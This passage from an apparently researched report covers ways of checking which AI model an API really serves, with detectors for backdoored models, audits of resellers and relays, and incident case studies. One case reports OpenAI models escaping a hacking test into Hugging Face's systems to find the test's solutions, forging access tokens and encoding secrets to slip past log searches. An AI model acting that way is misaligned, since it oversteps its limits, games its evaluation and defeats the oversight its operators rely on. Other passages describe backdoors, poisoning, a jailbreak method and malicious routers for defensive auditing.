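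| Detector | What it needs | Main result | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 36 of 41 found, no false alarms on 13 clean models | Developer, host of open weights, evaluator with the weights |
| Gradient-based search (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights and the behaviour to look for | No planted trigger recovered | The same |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean public model | Often ranked subjects near the trigger highly; weak on censorship | The same |
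| Weight reading (Khilar) | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two tiny models | Developer; others if they can get the base model |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Millions of queries and the behaviour to look for | Trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, when already in the pool | Anyone who can afford the queries |
| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Up to 200 queries and a way to recognise bad output | 5 of 6 backdoored models flagged, and 1 of 6 clean ones | Anyone, including an API customer |

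The developer is best placed to find hidden behaviour because it has the weights, earlier versions of the model and the training data, which it can search for suspicious phrases. An outside evaluator needs the developer to supply the weights or run the weight-based tests on its behalf. A later section covers how often evaluators get such access. A company that hosts open-weight models already has the weights and could scan them before offering a model to customers.

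A customer of that host can also download the published weights and have them scanned, but the host may not be serving those files. For a closed model such as Curlew 2, the insurer can run only the query-based tests, which are the least likely to find the contractor's reference code.

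## Measurements of which model a live API serves

Researchers call it substitution when a provider serves a different or degraded model under the advertised name. Customers are more likely to detect this than a backdoor, because a replacement model tends to answer a little differently even without a secret trigger. But the genuine model's answers also vary, because it picks its words partly at random, so a tester has to look for patterns across many answers instead of comparing two.

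### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem, which asks whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights on its own machine, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. It then measures the gap between the two sets with the Maximum Mean Discrepancy:

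MMD = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

Here z and z′ are two answers from the reference, w and w′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is the average over all such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues define k as the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character.

Suppose reference answers match each other at 12 positions on average, endpoint answers match each other at 14, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer at 10. The MMD is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To test whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers into two new sets, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the tester concludes that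 the endpoint and the reference differ.

In trials with 25 Wikipedia passages and about ten answers to each, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked. (A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) It detected every swap for a different model, except swaps between some Llama models, of which it caught about three in four. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

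*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires running the genuine model on the tester's own machine. For each prompt, the local model generates, say, 99 answers, then scores them and the endpoint's answer by how strongly it would have favoured their words. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If its answers repeatedly rank near one end, the endpoint differs from the local model in some way. The queries can look like ordinary traffic, which makes it hard for a dishonest host to detect them and route them to the genuine model. However, the test works only for open-weight models, and Zhu, Ye and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

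### Recognising a model by its habits

Both of those tests can show that two sources differ, but not which model is answering. LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, is designed to identify the model. It sends a few specially written questions, converts the answers into numbers, and finds the nearest entry in a database of known models. It can only identify models in that database, and a provider that recognises the questions could treat them differently from other requests.

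In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used ordinary questions to ask 165 models for random or favourite numbers, letters, words, colours, animals and cities, and for a coin flip. Posing these ten tasks in four languages gave 40 sets of one-word answers per model and cost $34.44 in total. The models' number choices were far from random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly picked 47, Llama 3.3 mostly picked 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

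Bruckner compares two models by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, and different models 0.463 apart. With all 40 sets, a threshold that wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models also wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight sets, or about 120 one-word answers, both error rates rise to 10.6%. He excluded models that always reason before they answer, including several flagship models, because hidden reasoning changes how they arrive at the word.

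### Serving noise and hidden prompts

The latest version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests on text need many queries and still fail to detect subtle substitutions. It also finds that normal serving noise makes methods based on log-probabilities fail. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. They shift slightly between identical requests because chips process each request together with other customers' requests, and successive requests may go to different machines. The paper recommends proof from secure hardware instead, which a later section covers.

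Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got much better results from log-probabilities in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeat this several times on two occasions, so that most of the noise averages out, and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two occasions and n is the number of tokens. They tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models. S ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for Model Equality Testing.

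The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Chauvin and colleagues test for any change to an endpoint, including new chips or serving software. A customer checking whether a host serves the right model has to distinguish substitution from those harmless changes, and a very sensitive measure doesn't help with that. The measure also requires log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter.

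A hidden system prompt causes a similar problem, because the genuine model answers differently when an honest provider adds its own instructions to every request. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged such providers in 67% of cases and the rank-based test in 53%. AgentProv reduces the false-positive rate to 7% by ignoring the text and comparing which tools the model calls, since tool choice comes from training and depends less on the prompt. It still detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models.

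| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted reference | The two sources answer differently | A hidden prompt can look like substitution |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The genuine model on its own machine | The two sources answer differently | Open-weight models only |
| LLMmap | A database of known models | The answers resemble another model's | It can't name a model outside the database |
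| One-word answers (Bruckner) | About 120 or more answers from each source | The two models have different habits | Unsuitable for models that always reason first |
| Log-probability tracking | An endpoint that returns log-probabilities | Something has changed | It doesn't reveal what changed |
| AgentProv | A model that calls tools, and a trusted reference | The two models use tools differently | No use for text-only services |

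Most of these methods need a trusted reference. An insurer that buys Curlew 2 from a reseller can compare the reseller's outputs with those from the developer's API. If the insurer buys from the developer, it has no more trusted reference and can only check whether today's model behaves like last month's.

### Hosts of open-weight models

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as genuine and allowed a false alarm rate of 1%. Even so, 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers that didn't match the published weights. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon Bedrock on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI and that the company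 didn't see the results before publication.

Some of the gaps were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than they should have been, which a wrong sampling setting could cause, so the gap doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any technique that would change the answers. One of them, Together, said it quantized models and still passed. Larger gaps correlated moderately with larger differences in accuracy on programming problems.

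These results are more than two years old, and hosts have changed their software many times since. Bruckner's survey from July 2026 suggests that the differences persist. He had enough data to compare 34 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the two hosts' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The largest distance, 0.716, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and is well above the typical distance between unrelated models. Quantization and updated weights are possible innocent explanations. He also found that Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as a proprietary model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from one model usually are. On its own, this is a lead to investigate, because the method assigns a model to the right family only 59.5% of the time.

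Chauvin and colleagues measured how often endpoints change under the same name. They checked 189 of them at ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found likely changes at these rates at six of the providers:

| Provider | Endpoints | Likely changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
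| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |

At about one change a year, a deployer that uses a model for two years after testing it should expect the model to differ slightly from the version it tested. Many of these changes may be harmless software updates, which the method can't distinguish from new weights. The figures for Azure and Crusoe are based on only one or two changes each.

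### Seventeen shadow APIs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, whose definition of shadow APIs appeared earlier, found these services by reading researchers' code. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led to more papers and services, until they had found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. People with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the team finished writing.

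Zhang and colleagues audited three services in depth, which they call A, E and H. They chose these because they were popular, open to the public, and sold all the models the team wanted to test. The results are therefore weak evidence about the other 14 services, as they acknowledge. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each service, 24 endpoints in all, and compared them with the developers' own APIs.

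LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to the wrong model. At three more, it named the right model but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. The 11 failures were a mixed group:

| Model sold | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model |
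| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An earlier version of DeepSeek V3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason first |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |

The last three rows match four endpoints to larger or newer models from the same family. A seller trying to save money has little reason to serve those, so LLMmap may have misidentified closely related models. The GPT-5 match also looks doubtful, because services A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with nine billion parameters should have done far worse, so LLMmap probably returned the nearest entry in its database rather than the model that was answering. These endpoints still behaved differently from the official ones, but the audit can't establish that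 11 sellers' claims were false.

The most damaging result came from Gemini-2.5-flash, which LLMmap identified correctly at all three services. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, the official API answered 83.82% correctly and the three services about 37%. On a legal benchmark, the services trailed the official API by 40 to 43 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest the services ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced to save money. The services could also have cut off long inputs or rewritten the prompts. Their MedQA scores were within one percentage point of each other, which may mean they shared a supplier or handled the test requests in the same way. Identity tests can easily miss a cut in reasoning, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit for it.

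A substituted model can also score almost as well as the official one on a particular benchmark. The team ran Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent replacement for GPT-4o-mini at service H, and it scored 42.93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The official GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61%. A customer who checked only GPQA would hardly have noticed a swap, although the same two models scored 3.33% and 14.44% on AIME. A deployer therefore has to test both whether it has the right model and whether that model performs well, because a good result on one test isn't much evidence about the other.

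The services also distorted safety tests. FlipAttack scrambles the text of harmful requests to get models to answer them. Under this attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 on a harmfulness scale through the official API, but only about 0.67 through the three services. A researcher who used one of them would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is. The team found no link between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, though with only 24 endpoints it could have missed a weak link.

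### How much a failed check proves

Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's error rates on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed the dishonest ones in 5%. Both rates are low, but the probability that a flagged endpoint is dishonest also depends on how common dishonest endpoints are.

Suppose a tester checks 1,000 endpoints and one in ten cheats. The test flags 95 of the 100 cheats and 27 of the 900 honest endpoints, so a flagged endpoint is guilty with probability 95/122, or about 78%. If only one in a hundred cheats, the test flags 9.5 of the ten cheats on average and 29.7 of the 990 honest endpoints:

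| Share of endpoints that cheat | Chance that a flagged endpoint cheats | Chance that an endpoint that passes cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 0.05% |

The same flag should therefore worry a customer of an anonymous reseller much more than a customer of a large cloud company. In both cases, a pass is strong evidence against the kinds of swap the test can detect.

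A second test helps if its errors differ from the first test's. On the same six endpoints, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest trials and caught 81.33% of dishonest ones. If its errors were independent of LLMmap's, a flag from both would raise the probability of dishonesty from 24% to about 85%. But a hidden system prompt or an unusual sampling setting could cause errors in both tests, so the true figure is probably lower.

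Laboratory error rates may also be too optimistic. According to AgentProv's figures, Model Equality Testing has a 67% false alarm rate when a provider adds a hidden prompt. If the detection rate stays at 81.33%, a positive result would raise the estimated probability that such a provider is serving a different model from 10% to only 12%. A deployer that gets a positive result should therefore first ask the provider about system prompts, precision and settings. It can then repeat the test with those differences removed.

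### Relays and occasional swaps

A relay is an intermediary that forwards requests to models it doesn't run. In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues published tests of 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the official models answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They then sent these questions to the relays and the official APIs. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This is only weak evidence that cheap relays are worse, because the sample wasn't random and a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time if price made no difference. At the worst of them, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official API.

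The team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, five only the first time, two only the second time, and 19 never. At one relay that charged the official price, GPT-6 Astra performed as well as the official model in the first round. In the second, it sometimes claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet and sometimes answered the same question correctly, so part of the relay's traffic may have been going to an older model. The researchers didn't run the same comparison between two sets of official answers, so it's unclear how many of the changes were due to chance.

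A relay that swaps only some requests is harder to catch. Wu, Zhao and colleagues simulated this by mixing official answers with those of cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, they detected it in every simulation. When GPT-6 Luna, a relative of Astra, supplied a quarter of Astra's answers, they detected it in 4% of simulations, and when it supplied half, they detected it in 77.7%. They consider these figures optimistic because they chose the questions using the same cheaper models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) treats mixed traffic as a separate problem and tries to estimate what share of requests a relay diverts.

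Occasional swaps matter most for agents, which may call a model dozens of times in one task. If 2% of calls go to a bad machine and the calls are independent, an agent that makes 50 calls has a 64% chance of hitting at least one. *Ventor-QTest*, by Wu, Ying and colleagues, measured the average and worst deviations from the genuine model on seven hosted routes to DeepSeek models. Both measures had little relation to accuracy on GPQA, where each question needs only one answer. But where the worst deviations were large, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, fell as the tasks exposed the agent to more of the model's output. This fits the expected effect on agents, but with only seven routes the evidence is only suggestive.

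The relays' token counts may explain some of the flags. For the same request, the official API counted 36 input tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens per request. They may have been adding a long hidden prompt or inflating the count. All five had also failed the answer comparison in both rounds, so an added prompt, rather than a cheaper model, might have changed their answers. The team could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

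Four relays also returned tool calls in the first round although the request had forbidden them, and one relay returned 24 of the 30. None did so in the second round. Wu, Zhao and colleagues didn't run any of the calls, but an application that ran them automatically would have acted against its own instructions. They therefore advise customers to enforce such bans in their own software.

They found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless coding and setup requests. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 0.09% for requests of this kind. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined requests from agents with tools and login credentials, and reports routers that inserted harmful code and stole sensitive data. The OECD's incident database, in *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), reports that real cryptocurrency was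 stolen. The two studies' results are compatible, because an attacker gains little by tampering with a request that has no credentials to steal and no tools to misuse. An identity test might not catch such a router, since it can forward every request to the right model and change a single command in the reply.

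## Case reports of undisclosed origins, changes and compromises

Comparing answers can show that an endpoint differs from the genuine model, but rarely why. In the six cases below, from 2025 and 2026, the company involved eventually gave its own explanation.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, released Composer 2 in March 2026. It had built the model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The launch materials presented Composer 2 as a new Cursor model and named no outside base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

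Within days, a developer identified the base model from an identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in Cursor's API settings. A customer then asked about it in the Cursor forum, under *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, and quoted Kimi's licence, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. Cursor's revenue was about $2 billion a year, roughly eight times the revenue threshold.

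Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Another executive, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. DeepakNess' *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* reports that several Moonshot staff posted that Cursor had never approached them for a licence, then deleted the posts. The official Kimi account later said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. The terms of such an agreement can differ from those of the public licence, so Cursor may not have had to display the name.

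Robinson's figure makes it reasonable to argue that the base model hardly matters for coding quality. If three quarters of the computing came later, the later training probably shaped most of what a programmer notices, and customers can judge the finished product on their own code.

But the amount of computing spent on further training doesn't show how much of the base model remains. The hidden-unit tests described earlier could still identify a model after 750 billion more tokens of training, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived training meant to remove them. Cursor could also have added any amount of training without learning what was in Kimi's pretraining data. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi checkpoint as its predecessor, even though Cursor's share of the computing had risen to 85%. That increase raised the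 ratio of Cursor's computing to Moonshot's from 3 to about 5.7.

Some customers also care about origin for reasons unrelated to quality. A company that bans Chinese models couldn't have applied that ban to Composer 2. US agencies later accused Moonshot and five other firms of distilling American models, so the dispute over Kimi's training extends to products built on it.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

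Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs in the serving software that made Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse for some customers that summer.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Later that month, a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English could contain a Thai word. New code for choosing tokens also exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the servers drop the most probable token. A workaround that Anthropic added for a related problem in December 2024 had been hiding this bug. Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers thought they had fixed the cause of that problem.

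The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some customers got far more bad answers than others. The misrouted share peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Buying directly from the developer usually removes the most unknowns, but in this case direct customers had the highest rate of misrouting.

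Users began reporting the problem in early August, but their complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

Misrouting this rare was also hard to detect with benchmarks. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by about 0.6 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer were wrong. Chance alone typically moves such a score by more than a point. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

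In an early notice, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic said only that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected over almost a month. It gave the 16% figure later, in the postmortem. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems. The bugs account for the symptoms that users described, but Anthropic is the only source for the percentages.

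### An unauthorised prompt at xAI

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users would have assumed that it was following instructions xAI had approved.

In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody had changed the reply bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, so that the bot would give a specific response on a political topic. The statement covers the bot on X, not the API that xAI sells to developers, though a provider's employee could make the same kind of edit to an API.

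Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users spotted Grok's strange answers, which stopped after a few hours. xAI said the person who changed the system prompt had bypassed its review process but, as Neowin noted, didn't name them. xAI had also blamed an employee's unapproved edit in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

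Changing a system prompt takes one edit and no access to the weights, whereas planting a behaviour through training data takes preparation and often fails, as the poisoning experiments showed. The edit to Grok's prompt was easy to notice because it affected answers unrelated to South Africa. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, many readers might have taken them for the model's ordinary output.

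After the May incident, xAI set up round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Customers can read these prompts, but they can't confirm that xAI's servers use them. An employee who can bypass the review might also be able to keep a change out of the published prompts.

### Fallback from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic documented the fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Even so, customers and professional testers had trouble telling which model they were using.

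Classifiers block some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The API then returns its normal success code, with a field that marks the response as a refusal (Dora, *Claude Fable 5 Fallback to Opus 4.8 Explained*). Software that looks only for error codes would treat the refusal as an answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to detect a block and send the request to Opus 4.8.

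The limits on building rival models, described earlier, were much harder to see. Anthropic disclosed them in the system card, a long technical document published with the model. Hyrax (2026) quotes the card's list of methods, which includes rewriting the prompt and adding steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activations. But according to Tech Jacks Solutions, the API gave no sign when any of this happened. A developer who had read the system card would have known that some answers might be deliberately worse, but not which ones.

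Anthropic reversed its decision within two days and admitted it had made the "wrong tradeoff". These requests too would now fall back to Opus 4.8, according to a company post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

Anthropic reported that the disclosed classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure did not reliably predict the rate for any one customer. Hyrax cites an analysis in which the classifiers fired in 20.9% of trials in one of Anthropic's benchmark runs. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. One user concluded that the names of his connected tools, including one that mentioned the global burden of disease, had triggered the biology classifier before he typed anything. Anthropic says of its later Opus 5 and 5.5 models that files, search results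 and stored memory can all cause a fallback. An insurer that sends claim letters with toxicology reports attached might therefore have its requests moved to another model without asking anything unusual.

The service behind the Fable 5 name also kept changing. After a suspension linked to US export controls, it returned in July with stricter filters for coding and security work. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model's score on the Apex Sway benchmark was about ten points lower than in June. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

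### A compromised gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that a company runs itself to send requests to many model providers through one interface. It typically holds the company's keys for all of those providers. People who installed the latest version on 24 March 2026 from PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, thought it was an ordinary update.

Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of the LiteLLM package contained malware. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated the company's own. LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. An earlier compromise of Trivy seems to have exposed the credentials that the attackers used to upload packages to PyPI, bypassing the normal release steps.

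A mistake by the attackers exposed the compromise. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts. On a machine at the research company FutureSearch, this file launched copies of itself until the machine crashed, as Integrity360 describes. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) identified 1.82.8 first and added 1.82.7 in a later update. If the attackers had not added the startup file, 1.82.7 might have gone undetected for much longer.

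Customers looking for guidance on LiteLLM's public GitHub page found hundreds of spam comments from bots. Somebody using the owner's account had closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the author's accounts.

The company later said the packages had been available for about 40 minutes. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM used a wider window in its instructions, telling anyone who had installed an unpinned version before 16:00 UTC to check for the malware. According to a GitLab advisory, everyone who had run the bad versions should assume that their credentials were exposed.

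LiteLLM's official Docker image was not affected because it pinned the exact version of each package it used. To check its older releases, the company compared each published file with its source code, and LiteLLM says an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the result. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the malware altered prompts or answers. But part of it was in the file that runs the gateway, where an attacker could have altered both, and testing the models themselves would not have revealed the compromise.

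### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores the weights of millions of models, and people who download them expect to get the files the uploader put there. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of their hacking ability and into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Anyone who relies on a model stored on Hugging Face also needs to know whether the OpenAI models could have altered its files.

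noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the intruder gained full control of a production machine, administrator rights over several internal server clusters, and write access to source code. It is less clear whether those rights extended to the stored weights, but an intruder who can change the software that delivers files may be able to alter what users receive without touching the stored files.

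Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and, a stronger assurance, that it had verified its software packages and container images as clean. A fuller report on 27 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets apparently connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. The company's review also found no unauthorised changes to its source code, and the published packages matched their expected digests.

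A digest is a short number computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the digest, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same digest. A developer that kept its original weights, or a customer that recorded a model's digest before the break-in, can therefore check that model without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. The earlier digest has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed, so a model that had a backdoor from the start would pass. API customers depend on the host to make this check.

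Access logs are weaker evidence. The agent had obtained a key for signing access tokens and could issue itself valid ones, so a forged request could look legitimate. It had also encoded the secrets in its traffic, so simple log searches recovered only a quarter of them. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding.

The agent's behaviour makes tampering less likely in this case. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that every destructive cloud command the agent issued was a simulation. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor in a popular model wouldn't be so careful, so this offers little reassurance about future break-ins. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that a finding of no unauthorised packages doesn't mean nobody had write access. When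 noze wrote its account, no independent forensic report had confirmed the company's conclusions.

### How the cases came out, and how many did not

These cases establish that undisclosed bases, faulty servers, secret prompt changes and compromised gateways occur at real companies, including well-known ones. They also show what tends to expose them:

| Case | What gave it away | Time to discovery |
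|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | A model identifier in the API settings | Days |
| Anthropic's bugs | Persistent complaints | About three weeks until Anthropic investigated |
| Grok's prompt | Political answers to unrelated questions | Hours |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | Anthropic's own system card | No more than two days |
| LiteLLM | A crashed machine | About an hour |
| Hugging Face | Security alerts | About two and a half days inside its systems |

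All six cases were discovered quickly, but this is partly because a change nobody notices never becomes a case report. None of the six involved a confirmed backdoor in a model's weights. A backdoor like the contractor's reference code in Curlew 2 would not crash machines or leave an odd name in the settings.

If N incidents occur and each has a probability d of becoming public, the expected number of reports is N × d. Six reports is the expected number for 12 incidents with d = 1/2, but also for 6,000 with d = 1/1,000, and d can't be estimated from the reports alone. The value of d also varies between companies, since journalists watch famous ones more closely and some companies publish more about their own mistakes. Anthropic appears twice here partly because it described its failures in detail, and a small host with worse faults might have said nothing.

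Estimating a rate requires a count of everything examined, including the cases without problems. The audits of live APIs have such a count for the endpoints they tested. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan that provides another. In November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. That is about 1.5 per million overall, and about one in 45,000 among repositories in GGUF, the file format that all five used.

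The scan found tampered chat templates, which format a conversation before it reaches the model, and a Windows program hidden in model files. A backdoor learned in training would leave neither of these signs. The rate also describes a single day. The account behind the largest campaign had uploaded its two models only two and four days earlier, and the scan couldn't count malicious models already removed.

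## Surveys of what developers disclose, and who checks it

Customers in these cases mostly learned about a model's origins or faults after they had started using it. Developers also publish documents that a deployer can read beforehand. Some do so voluntarily, and laws in the EU and California now require developers to publish certain facts about training data.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

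Since 2023, a group of academics has scored AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what went into the model (such as data and computing), 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it. One indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data.

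The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, it compiled the reports itself from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond, and these responses raised scores by almost ten points on average. Anthropic's score might therefore have been higher if it had written its own report.

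According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The two means aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the team made several of the others stricter. Four of the companies were also new to the Index, and without them the 2025 mean would have been about 49. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

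Training data was among the most opaque areas. Companies earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15% for describing it. Eight of the 13 earned nothing for the description. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported, so a deployer can't tell how much a published score reflects memorised answers.

Three well-known API providers did as follows:

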